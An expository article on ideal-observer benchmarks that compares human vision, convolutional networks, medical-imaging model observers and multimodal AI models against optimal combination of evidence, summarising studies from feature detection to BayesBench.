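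### Recognition by separate features

According to a common theory, people recognise an object in two steps, first detecting simple features such as line segments and then combining them. People can't choose to perform one step without the other, so the steps are hard to measure separately. Jordan Suchow and Denis Pelli got around this in *Learning to detect and combine the features of an object* (2013) by having a computer program take over one step at a time.

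Dambrot (2013), in *Step by step*, describes the set-up. The researchers invented an alphabet of letters composed of small striped patches. A patch can tilt left or right at each of nine positions in a grid, which gives 18 possible features. Each letter either has a given feature or lacks it, so there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible letters. People did three tasks:

- On their own, they identified a whole letter shown faintly in noise.
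- As the detector, they saw one faint feature at a time in noise, and the program combined the results in the best possible way to identify the letter.
- As the combiner, they saw the features that the program had detected, at high contrast. The patches were easy to see, but the noise had caused the program to make mistakes, so people had to work out which letter an imperfect set of features came from.

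When the program performs both steps, it is a restricted ideal observer, limited to detecting features separately before combining them. When a person performs one of the steps instead, any drop in performance comes from the person, because the program makes no avoidable errors in its step.

When people did both steps themselves, their efficiency relative to the two-step observer equalled the product of their efficiencies at detecting and combining. This is what should happen if the steps are separate and each loses its own share of the evidence. For example, someone who is 10% efficient at detecting and 70% efficient at combining should be 7% efficient overall.

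The second result is that restricting an ideal observer to two steps roughly halved its efficiency. Detecting each feature separately means deciding whether it is there, which discards how strong the evidence was. A feature that only just misses the criterion counts as absent, the same as one that left no trace. An unrestricted ideal observer keeps those differences and compares the whole image with every letter. The same restriction did not reduce people's performance, which suggests that they were already working in two steps. The person in the example, whose efficiency was 7% relative to the two-step observer, would therefore be at about 3.5% relative to the true ideal. Even if they performed each step perfectly, they would be unable to use about half of the evidence available to the true ideal.

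People also improved four times as fast at combining as at detecting, and after 1,000 trials they were seven times as efficient at combining. Suchow suggests this is why people learn the letters of a foreign alphabet quickly but barely improve at detecting a faint flicker after weeks of practice. The evidence comes from one artificial alphabet, and both researchers told Dambrot they would like to see the method tried on faces.

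### Following the losses through the eye

Geisler divides vision into stages differently, by calculating how well an ideal observer would do with the information that survives each stage. This "sequential" analysis begins with an exact description of the stimuli, including the random arrival of photons. It then adds a model of the eye up to some point, such as the blur of the lens or the absorption of light by the receptors. An ideal observer makes the best possible decision from the model's output. The observer's design usually has to change from stage to stage, because sharp and blurred images are best used in different ways.

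Suppose a person needs 50 units of light energy to detect a pattern. An ideal observer would need 1 unit if it used the light that reaches the eye, 2 units if it used the light after the lens has blurred it, and 5 units if it used only the photons that the receptors absorb. The lens then has an efficiency of 50% (1/2), the receptors 40% (2/5), and everything after the receptors 10% (5/50). Their product, 2%, is the person's efficiency for the whole task. An ordinary comparison with the ideal observer would give only this overall figure.

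The analysis can also show that the brain is not responsible for a change in performance. If people get worse at a task when the stimulus changes, and an ideal observer placed at the receptors gets worse by the same factor, later stages of processing are not needed to explain the decline. Geisler concludes that the stimuli and the eye's optics and receptors can account for many effects that researchers had attributed to neural processing. In the best-known example, which predates the method, people cannot tell certain physically different mixtures of light apart because the eye has only three types of cone pigment and the mixtures affect all three equally.

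Geisler's calculations covered choices between two stimuli. *Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (2002) extended them to the full alphabet and to letters seen out of the corner of the eye. The method's weakness is that its estimate of each loss depends on an accurate model of the eye. If the model has too much blur in the lens, losses that happen later in the visual system will be attributed to the optics.

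The experiments with objects and letters use strong visible noise, which makes it unnecessary to model the eye. The noise swamps the random arrival of photons and other early losses, so according to Geisler the remaining shortfall may reflect processing in the cortex. An efficiency of 5% in heavy noise therefore reflects losses in a different place from an efficiency of 5% for a faint flash in the dark.

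### What a low score means

*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* points out that human vision is adapted to natural scenes. When human efficiency is only 5%, part of the gap from ideal performance may therefore come from the choice of test rather than from crude vision.

The spot-finding experiments described above support this. Their four backgrounds ranged from white noise to noise with most of its power at low frequencies, as in natural scenes. Efficiency was lowest in white noise. People did better when the researchers passed the white-noise images, spot included, through a filter that gave the noise roughly the statistics of a natural scene. The filter was reversible, so it added no evidence and could not have helped the ideal observer. Myers and colleagues report that efficiency drops to about 20% in noise with most of its power at high frequencies, like that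 in a CT scan.

The number of possible answers may matter too. In *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, people chose between only four letters, in noise limited to a band of frequencies. The study used trained neural networks in place of the ideal observer. Human efficiency was 51% measured against all the networks together and 29% against the best one. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the networks did about as well as template matching, the known best strategy for this task. Even 29% is well above the 10% that Pelli and colleagues had found with 26 letters in broadband noise. The study suggests that the smaller set of letters helped, and also that the narrower noise caused less interference between the brain's frequency channels. Having fewer letters helps an ideal observer as well, but it may help people more because they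 can have trouble remembering 26 templates.

The ideal observer still sets the correct upper limit for the laboratory task. If people recognise cones in white noise with an efficiency of 5%, a machine could do far better at that task. But the 5% figure probably exaggerates how much a machine could improve on human vision in a kitchen or on a road.

### Is perception optimal?

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, quote several prominent researchers who claim that human perception is nearly optimal. This claim can be compatible with an efficiency of 5%, because it usually compares people with an optimal decision-maker that works from their noisy internal signals, whereas the benchmark works from the stimulus. Someone could therefore make the best possible use of poor internal signals, for example when combining sight and touch, and still have a very low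 efficiency.

Rahnev and Denison argue that the claim that human perception is optimal fails even by its own standard. They divide a perceptual decision into a likelihood, a prior, a set of costs and a decision rule. Most studies assume that the person has the same prior and costs as the experimenter and uses the best decision rule, and that Gaussian sensory noise is the only source of error. They review departures from these assumptions in eight classes of task. For instance, people's answers drift towards their answer on the previous trial, and their confidence often doesn't match their accuracy.

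Averages can hide such failures. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, over four sessions of 480 trials each. An unbiased observer would have favoured neither answer. In 57 of the 68 sessions, people favoured one answer more than chance could explain, and each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day. In such tasks some people favour one answer and some the other, so their biases can cancel out in the average and make the group look close to optimal even when few of its members are.

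Rahnev and Denison's deeper objection is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of assumptions. For example, someone who rarely reports a faint signal has a poor criterion if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but the same criterion may be ideal if that person feels that a false alarm is a kind of lie, and so worse than a miss. They conclude that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build models that test each part of a decision separately.

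The journal published 27 commentaries. One argued that optimality is a well-supported starting point because evolution favours organisms that perform well. Another agreed that the question was badly posed, and proposed that the distortions exist because they help the brain process information economically. A third objected that calling behaviour "suboptimal" still treats the optimum as the natural standard.

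Critics have said that Bayesian models have so many adjustable parts that they can explain anything. Hahn (2014) argues in *The Bayesian boom* that this depends on the task. In one experiment, people judged where a body lay from the reports of unreliable witnesses. That is plainly a problem of inference, and the task itself fixed the prior probabilities. In a well-known model of how people sort objects into categories, by contrast, the modeller has to choose how readily the model creates new categories, and sorting may not be inference in the first place.

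When an ideal observer serves as a benchmark, the experimenter chooses the priors, the noise and the scoring rule, so nobody can adjust the ceiling afterwards to fit the data. Hidden assumptions still affect how to interpret a person's shortfall, though. A stable bias towards one answer lowers accuracy but not d′, so a gap in accuracy can reflect poor sensitivity, a poor criterion or both. A criterion that varies from trial to trial is harder to separate out, because it also lowers the measured d′ and looks just like internal noise. People's preferences can also make them fall short of the ideal observer, if they give false alarms more weight than the scoring rule does. Experimenters can reduce this last problem by telling people the penalty for each kind of mistake, or avoid it by showing two images and asking which contains the signal, although Rahnev and Denison note that people have biases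 there too.

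## How close to optimal are trained networks at detecting known patterns?

A trained neural network can detect a known pattern in noise almost as well as the ideal observer, but only if the pattern suits the network's design. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer network designed to classify photographs. They simulated a camera pointed at a grey field, with about 300 photons reaching each pixel and the random arrival of photons as the only noise. The network's task was to detect whether a faint pattern was present. They trained a new copy on 300,000 images for each combination of pattern and contrast. They compared the network with the ideal observer and a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that learns a weight for each pixel and sums the weighted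 values.

They measured contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the contrast needed to reach a d′ of 1.5. Squaring the ratio of two sensitivities gives an efficiency.

| Pattern | Network's sensitivity (ideal = 100%) | Network's efficiency | SVM's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 97% | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Faces | 94% | 0.89 | about 0.11 |
| Repeating textures | 82% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Irregular textures | about 33% | about 0.11 | about 0.11 |
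| Stripe pattern with its pixels scrambled | 30% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each face was a single known photograph, so the network had to detect a particular image rather than recognise a person. The textures came from cellular automata, simple rules that build a picture row by row. Some rules eventually produce a repeating pattern, while others never do. The study gives figures from 2.5 to 5 for how far the network's sensitivity fell below the ideal observer's on irregular textures, and the table uses 3.

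The network also matched the ideal observer when a striped patch could appear in any of 16 places instead of one. This uncertainty roughly halved the ideal observer's sensitivity and reduced the SVM's to about a quarter of its previous level.

These results don't hold for every network. Two older designs, VGG-16 and AlexNet, came close to the ideal observer on high-contrast stripes but had only about half its sensitivity to faces, which is an efficiency of about a quarter. Reith and Wandell did little to tune either network's training, so both might do better with more tuning.

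### Why irregular textures are hard

For a known pattern on a known background, the ideal observer calculates

score = Σᵢ Nᵢ · ln(bᵢ/aᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of photons counted at pixel i, bᵢ is the number expected there if the pattern is present, and aᵢ is the number expected if it is absent. It answers "present" when the score is above a criterion. The order of the pixels makes no difference to a sum, so scrambling them leaves the ideal observer's performance unchanged.

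The SVM ignores the arrangement of the pixels too, and its efficiency is about the same in every row of the table. The ideal rule is a weighted sum of pixels, so an SVM with the right weights would have matched it, and the shortfall must come from training. Reith and Wandell trained the SVM on only 10,000 images, because they found that it had stopped improving by that number, and capped each training run at 1,000 steps.

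ResNet-18, a convolutional network, has a different problem. It slides small filters over the image (7 by 7 pixels in the first layer) and applies the same weights everywhere. This works for stripes and faces, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and similar edges turn up in many places. In an irregular texture every neighbourhood is different, so the best rule needs a separate weight for each pixel. Reith and Wandell point out that the first layer has only about 2% as many weights as the ideal rule. But the whole network has about 11 million, far more than the ideal rule needs, so a shortage of weights can't be the full explanation, and how the network shares them across the image probably matters more.

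Near-optimal detection also seems to depend on training for the specific task. The 18 image classifiers that Peiris and colleagues tested had an efficiency of only about 0.00007, so they can't be making much use of the useful detail in the images, even though they may take in more of it than people do. Earlier work found that networks classify objects using a band of spatial frequencies two to four times as wide as the band people use.

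Later work tested whether networks also learn to use prior probabilities as an ideal observer does. In a cueing task, a marker shows where a target is most likely to appear, and people detect targets better there. An ideal observer shows the same effect because it gives more weight to evidence from the likelier place, so the effect doesn't require a limited supply of attention, which is how psychologists have often explained it. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, report that networks with no built-in attention mechanism learned to show cueing effects comparable to the ideal observer's. A related thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the comparison with 18 people on each of three tasks. *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in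 convolutional neural networks* examined 1.8 million units in such networks. Early layers responded to the target or the cue separately and later layers to both, roughly in the order of the ideal observer's calculation. A cueing effect that matches the ideal observer's doesn't show that a network is efficient, though, because an observer that wastes much of the evidence at every location could still benefit similarly from the cue.

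### Rating scanners with the Hotelling observer

Engineers make the most practical use of ideal observers in medical imaging. A gamma camera, for example, can image radiation from inside the body through a pinhole. A wider pinhole reduces noise by letting in more photons, but it also blurs the image. Testing every width on radiologists would take too long, so engineers can instead calculate how well an ideal observer would detect a tumour at each width and pick the best. At that width, the camera records the most evidence about whether a tumour is present, though radiologists may not be able to use all of it.

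Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The AUC equals the share of correct answers when an observer picks which of two images contains the signal, so the formula for that task converts an AUC into a d′.

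Anatomy varies from patient to patient, so an ideal observer needs to know the probability of every possible background, which usually nobody can write down. The common substitute is the Hotelling observer, the best of all observers that simply add up weighted pixels. Its weights are

w = K⁻¹ Δg

where Δg is the average image with the signal minus the average image without it, and K is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how closely each pair of pixels varies together.

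Suppose a signal brightens one pixel by 1 unit and leaves its neighbour unchanged. Each pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are correlated at 0.8 because the background is smooth. An observer that uses only the first pixel has a d′ of 1. The Hotelling observer subtracts 0.8 times the neighbour's brightness from the first pixel's. This cancels much of the background variation and raises d′ to 1.67.

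If the variation is Gaussian and has the same covariance with and without the signal, the Hotelling observer is the ideal observer. Otherwise it can perform worse than the ideal observer, because it uses only averages and covariances. It can also be hard to calculate, because even for a 64 by 64 pixel image, the covariance matrix K has nearly 17 million entries.

### Training a network to approximate the ideal observer

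Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, trained convolutional networks to approximate the ideal observer. They used simulated images labelled "signal" or "no signal", and the network outputs the probability that an image contains the signal. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

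This penalty pushes the network towards the true posterior. Suppose that 30% of the images with a certain appearance contain the signal. A network that reports a probability q for them pays an average penalty of

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.3. A flexible enough network with enough training data would therefore learn the exact posterior for every image, and ranking images by their posterior is all the ideal observer does. Simulation helps with the data, because the researchers could add fresh noise to each background every time they used it.

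| Task | Network's AUC | Hotelling observer's AUC | Network's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, blank background | 0.890 | 0.831 | 99% |
| Known signal, random lumpy background | 0.907 | 0.808 | 95% |
| Signal of random place and shape, lumpy background | 0.853 | 0.508 | 95% |
| Known signal, background like a mammogram | 0.887 | 0.845 | unknown |

The Hotelling observer falls short even on a blank background because the noise in that task is not Gaussian. In the third task it performs close to chance, because the signal can appear anywhere and its average over all positions is almost zero. In the last task its AUC looks respectable, but after conversion to d′ its efficiency is only about 70% of the network's.

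For the blank background, the efficiencies in the table are based on an exact formula for the ideal observer's answer. For the lumpy backgrounds, Zhou and colleagues used Markov-chain Monte Carlo, which samples hundreds of thousands of backgrounds that could plausibly lie behind an image, calculates the evidence for a signal as if each one were the true background, and averages the results. Each comparison with the ideal observer used only 400 test images, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little.

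Nobody had adapted the Monte Carlo method to the mammogram-like background, so the network could only be tested with two weaker checks. It has to do at least as well as the Hotelling observer, and adding more layers has to stop improving its performance. A network could pass both checks and still perform well below the ideal observer. For instance, ResNet-18 easily beat a linear classifier on repeating textures, but its efficiency was only 0.67. If a network that falls short like this is used as the benchmark, people and machines measured against it look more efficient than they are. *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks* (2020) extended the approach to tasks where the observer must also say where the signal is.

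Another way to make the calculation manageable is to first summarise each image in a few numbers, called channels, each a weighted sum of the pixels. This may lose some information, but channels are "efficient" if an ideal observer does nearly as well with them as with the full image. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (Zhou, 2026) builds them one at a time while solving for the Hotelling weights. The first channel is the signal itself, and each later one is what the current estimate of the weights does not yet account for, so no channel repeats another and the method doesn't need to invert K.

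In a simulation with 4,096 pixels per image, 25 channels built from 400 background images were enough to nearly match the Hotelling observer, and 30 came close to the ideal observer. This required knowing the noise statistics in advance. The 400 images were only for building the channels, and Zhou used another 10,000 to set up the Hotelling observer that worked from those channels.

### Searching a whole image

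Linear observers do worst when the target's location is unknown, as it is for radiologists looking for a tumour. In *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (2024), Jonnalagadda, Barufaldi and colleagues simulated breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray scan that produces a stack of slices. The targets were specks 0.3 mm across and masses about 7 mm across. When the target could appear at only one known location on a single slice, a channelized Hotelling observer, which is linear, and a trained network both had an AUC close to 0.999. With 100,000 possible locations, the Hotelling observer's AUC fell by 0.23 for specks and 0.20 for masses, while the network's fell by about 0.01 and 0.02.

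The likely reason is that some normal tissue resembles a target, and the more places an observer has to check, the more likely it is to find a convincing lookalike. The network can apparently learn how these lookalikes differ from real targets, while the Hotelling observer can't because it treats anatomy as Gaussian noise.

Twelve radiologists who searched the same kind of images beat the Hotelling observer at finding specks in single slices and masses in full stacks. The network beat the radiologists on full stacks but did not differ significantly from them on single slices. However, each radiologist saw only 14 images per condition, and the network had trained on about 1,500 scans from the same simulator. Jonnalagadda and colleagues did not calculate an ideal observer's performance. But since an AUC can't exceed 1, a network that scores about 0.98 or higher has almost no room to improve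 on that scale, even if its efficiency is well below 1.

Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2020), in *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images*, compared people with the ideal observer in searches of single images and stacks. Average human efficiencies ranged from 0.37 to 0.83. They also separated misses where the person never looked at the signal from misses where the person looked at it and still answered "absent". According to Jonnalagadda and colleagues, earlier studies attribute people's trouble finding tiny specks in a stack to the first kind of miss. Specks are hard to see out of the corner of the eye, and people don't explore the whole stack.

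A model called an "ideal observer" doesn't always set the upper limit on performance. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026) describes one that ignores weak visual features and is meant to predict how people search, so an observer using the full image could score higher. Ignoring weak features improved the model's performance, especially in a version that didn't account for correlations in the noise. It also reduced the number of training images needed for stable results from about 600 to 200.

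### When a cleaner image contains less information

Removing noise from an image can make it look far better while destroying some of the information in it. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured this with simulated nuclear medicine images. The task was to detect a small blurred spot at a known place on a random lumpy background. They trained networks to turn each noisy image into its noise-free original, then tested several observers on the images before and after denoising.

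Both the Hotelling observer and a network trained to approximate the ideal observer detected the spot less well in the denoised images, even though denoising improved the usual measures of image quality. The typical error per pixel fell from 75 to about 11, and a standard score of similarity to the noise-free image rose from 0.37 to about 0.95, where 1 is identical. Denoising networks with more layers produced better quality scores but worse detection.

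A simpler set of denoising networks showed where information was lost. A version of the Hotelling observer had an AUC of 0.638 on the noisy images and 0.616 on the output of a 15-layer network. In terms of d′, the observer performed as if it had only about 70% of the original evidence. Nearly all of the loss happened in the last layer, which merges 32 filtered versions of the image into one.

This happens because the network's training penalty weights every pixel equally. A small, faint spot contributes very little to the penalty, so the network can score well while smoothing the spot away. When Li and colleagues made the spot about twice as wide, they found no significant loss.

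Light denoising did help a network with only a few layers detect the spot. The benefit disappeared when either the detector or the denoising network had more layers. Like the classifier that Turgeman and Tirer studied, a detector with few layers is too limited to make full use of the original image, so it benefits when another network does some of the processing. Denoising cannot help an ideal observer, which already makes full use of the original.

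The study tested no people, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would gain or lose from denoising. They might gain if they handle noise as poorly as the shallow network, but they couldn't recover a spot that the denoising had erased. One remedy is to include detection in the denoiser's training objective. *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising* (2022) did this for simulated low-dose CT scans and found that it could improve detection at the expense of image quality as usually measured. Designers can choose how much of that quality to give up.

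## Do AI models combine text and images as an ideal observer would?

Most of the AI models researchers have tested give more weight to the more reliable source, as an ideal observer would, but they often adjust the weights too little. This standard for weighting comes from research on cue combination, the merging of several sources of evidence about the same quantity.

### Weighting each source by its reliability

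Suppose someone looks at a ridge while feeling it with their fingers, and has to judge its height. Their estimates from sight are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Their estimates from touch are also right on average, but with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the two errors are independent. If sight gets a weight of w and touch gets the rest, the variance of the combined estimate is

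w²σ²_sight + (1 − w)²σ²_touch

which is smallest when

w = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

Each estimate should therefore have a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. The variances here are 4 and 16, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. If the ridge looks 58 mm high and feels 53 mm high, the best estimate is 57 mm.

The combined estimate has a variance of 3.2, lower than sight alone. A plain average would have a variance of 5, so this person would do better to ignore touch than to give it equal weight. Dividing the ideal variance by the actual one gives an efficiency of 0.64 for the plain average and 0.8 for sight alone.

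*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* states that the rule assumes both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent and Gaussian. If the errors are not Gaussian, the rule still gives the best weighted average, but a method that isn't a weighted average might do better.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow the rule. Four people judged the height of a simulated ridge about 55 mm high, which they saw through 3D glasses and felt through motorised devices on the thumb and index finger. To make sight less reliable, the researchers scattered the dots that formed the visible ridge, using four levels of noise. They first measured how well each person judged height by sight alone and by touch alone, then presented both together, sometimes with the visible and felt heights up to 6 mm apart. When the heights differed, the position of a person's judgment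 between them showed how much weight the person gave each sense.

The smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect by touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. By sight, the smallest detectable difference rose from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. According to the formula, the weight given to sight should fall from about 0.82 to 0.15, and people's actual weights followed the prediction closely. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present. None of them noticed that the seen and felt heights sometimes differed.

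This optimum is a restricted ideal observer, because it takes the noise in each of the person's senses as given.

A person can match the ideal observer's average weights without combining sight and touch. Someone who relied on sight alone on 80% of trials and on touch alone on the rest would give the same average answer as the ideal observer. But their variance would be 6.4, twice the ideal, because they would never average out the errors of the two senses. Researchers call this cue switching and check for it by measuring the variance as well as the weights.

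The two checks can disagree. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, had 36 people judge the position of a flash and a burst of noise. The researchers adjusted the flash until each person located it about as precisely as the sound, which made equal weights close to ideal. On average, the variance of people's judgments fell by as much as the rule predicts, but they gave sight too much weight, and the excess was statistically significant for 20 of the 36. This is possible because variance changes little near the optimum. With two equally reliable cues, a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the variance by only 4%. Meijer and colleagues suggest that people may have allowed for the flash and the sound coming from different places, in which case merging them would be a mistake.

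### Nine models against an optimal combiner

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, adapted this method into a test for AI models called BayesBench. It has four estimation tasks:

- the position of a marker on a line
- the ratio of two lines' lengths
- the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path
- the duration of a conversation, from its transcript

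The first three tasks come as text, as an image, or as both. In the text version of the marker task, for example, a row of characters represents the line and a "0" represents the marker. Ma and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several small ones, and told them to answer with a number and no reasoning. They couldn't fully turn off reasoning in GPT-5 Mini, so they set it to the lowest level.

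For each task, Ma and colleagues took a model's answers from text alone and from the image alone, and calculated the error of the best weighted average of the two. They divided this by the model's error when it had both sources to get an error ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model did as well as the weighted average, and a higher ratio means it did better. They calculated the ratio for two versions of the average. One gives more weight to the source whose answers vary less. The other also uses the true values to correct each source's systematic errors, and allows for errors that the two sources share.

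GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined text and images poorly, especially in the path task. Its error there was 0.01 from text alone and 0.2 from the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. Its image error was the lowest of the nine models, but its text error was so much lower that the image was almost useless. If the errors are independent, the best weight for the image is about 0.25%, and a weight of just 10% would more than double the error, to about 0.022. When GPT-5 Mini had both sources, the image still influenced its answers too much.

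An ordinary accuracy test would hardly show this, because an error of 0.022 is small. The same behavior could cause larger errors where the good source is less dominant, or where the bad one is worse than a clean drawing of a path. Adding a second source did not reliably help the other models either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were each more accurate with both sources than with either one alone on two of the three tasks, and only Llama-4 Maverick improved on all three.

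### How a model can beat an "optimal" reference

Llama-4 Maverick did better than the optimal combiner. This is possible because the combiner is optimal only among linear unbiased methods, which are weighted averages with no systematic error, whatever the true value.

Giving up either restriction can reduce the error. Suppose the true values in a task have a standard deviation of 2 around a known average, and an unbiased estimate has an error with the same standard deviation. Moving every estimate halfway towards the average halves the mean squared error, from 4 to 2, although it makes estimates of extreme values systematically wrong. An ideal observer that knows the prior does this. The models in BayesBench could see earlier trials, so they could learn roughly what range to expect, and their answers often leaned towards the middle of it, as people's do. A model could also reduce the error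 by changing its weights from item to item. Ma and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, because a flexible nonlinear method predicted Maverick's combined answers from its separate ones better than any weighted average did.

A model may also read text or an image differently when it has both. The image of a path could help it follow the written description, and you couldn't tell this from its answers to text alone. Research on people has the same problem, because the standard test, according to *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making*, assumes that people use the same part of the evidence with one cue as with two, although they may stop paying attention at different moments.

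Ma and colleagues suggest that Maverick combines cues more efficiently than people do, since people in earlier experiments only matched such a combiner. But those experiments used different tasks with different noise, so people might beat the combiner on this task too. Maverick also did not exceed the limit set by the evidence. The written description of a path contains enough information for an almost exact answer, as GPT-5 Mini's error of 0.01 shows, so the ceiling on that task is near-perfect accuracy. The combiner's ceiling is lower because it starts from the model's own mistakes. Beating any restricted ideal observer shows only that the model was free of some restriction placed on that observer.

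### Consistency is different from efficiency

A model is consistent with Bayes' rule if its answers change as the rule prescribes when the evidence changes, even if its efficiency is low. BayesBench measures consistency separately from efficiency, with a Bayesian Consistency Score.

The score measures how much a model relies on the current item and how much on its prior, meaning what it expects from earlier items. Ma and colleagues made five changes that should each increase reliance on the prior: blurring the images, increasing the blur over the session, warning the model that the data were noisy, telling it the range of recent values, and letting it see more of the earlier trials. For each change, a model gets +1 if its weight on the prior rises or stays the same, and −1 if the weight falls. It gets 0 if the weight goes above 0.9, because the model is then practically ignoring the current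 item. With five changes and three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

GPT-5 Mini has the highest total, at 11.9, followed by Maverick at 10.9. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are at about 7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is at 0.7, about what random changes would produce. GPT-5 Mini is therefore the most consistent model, even though it combined text and images poorly for its accuracy. The score doesn't measure that problem because it compares the current item with past ones, not text with images. It also counts only the direction of a change. A model that raised its weight on the prior from 0.10 to 0.11 when the ideal was 0.50 would get full marks, as would one whose weight never changed.

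Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured the size of the change as well. They gave six open-weight models (which anyone can download) an image of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence about its position. The marker ranged from a sharp dot to a wide, noisy blob, and the sentence from an exact value to a broad interval, with six levels of each. For each of the 36 combinations, they calculated the weight an ideal observer would give the image if it read the image only as precisely as the model did. They then plotted the model's weight against the ideal one. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts its weight as much as it should, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust at all.

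| Model | Slope if the interval is treated as Gaussian | Slope if every value in the interval is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models adjusted in the right direction, but how close they came to ideal depends on the generative model behind the benchmark. Every model falls short in the right-hand column, which is the fairer test because a sentence that places the marker between 0.3 and 0.5 gives no reason to favor values near 0.4. Two of the models look almost perfect under the usual Gaussian formula, which does favor those values.

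Much of the apparent weighting was also closer to switching between cues. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers repeated the midpoint of the interval. An average weight of 0.3 on the image could therefore mean that a model copied the sentence on most trials and read the image on the rest, which loses the benefit of averaging the two. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler's markings, which made the image much harder to read, five models almost stopped using it, with average weights of 0.07 or less where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. Qwen3-VL-32B made the opposite mistake, putting 70% of the weight on the image when the image was sharp and the sentence gave the exact value.

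Xie and Alanwar could not calculate a trustworthy ideal for every task. In another experiment, they recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked the models for the colour. Using the word "banana" in the question instead of "object" made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to give the colour in the image. Xie and Alanwar tried to predict the ideal size of this effect from each model's expectations about bananas. But the same calculation was off by up to 32 points for objects with no usual colour, where expectations shouldn't matter, so they dropped the calculation and reported only the effect.

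Training can also teach a model to ignore a source altogether. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, which controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In a scene that allowed ten different tasks, it carried out a swapped instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the layout of objects had always revealed the task during training, it carried out the swapped instruction at most 1% of the time and did the usual task instead. During training, an ideal observer would have lost nothing by ignoring the instructions in those scenes. The model failed the test because the layout no longer predicted the task. A second robot model with different training followed 28% of the swapped instructions in such scenes, but on 42% of attempts it completed neither task.

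### When the text and the image disagree

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) looked for the rule that models follow when a passage and an image support different answers. They assembled 2,765 conflicting pairs from scanned documents, photographs and street scenes. In one pair, used with a question about the colour of the sky, the passage describes it as overcast and grey, but the photograph shows it as blue. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced six different shares of each passage's words with random ones. They then showed all 36 versions of each pair to four small open-weight models.

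For each version, they calculated the odds a model gave to the passage's answer against the image's, with the question alone, with each source separately, and with both. Bayes' rule determines how the separate odds should combine if the sources are independent. Suppose the model has no preference from the question alone, favours "grey" by 8 to 1 after the passage alone, and favours "blue" by 4 to 1 after the image alone. With both, it should favour "grey" by 2 to 1.

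Real models may give one source more influence than the other, so Barua and colleagues added two weights:

s = π + β_text · e_text + β_image · e_image

Here s is the logarithm of the odds with both sources, π is the logarithm of the odds with the question alone, and each e is how much one source on its own shifts the log odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into adding. In the example, a weight of 0.5 on the text and 0.8 on the image, roughly what the team found for Qwen3.5-4B, would give nearly even odds, slightly in favour of "blue".

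They set the weights using versions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences on new pairs with both sources degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in preferences that each rule explains, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more decisive source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
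| Add both sources at full weight | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Two weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights, a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

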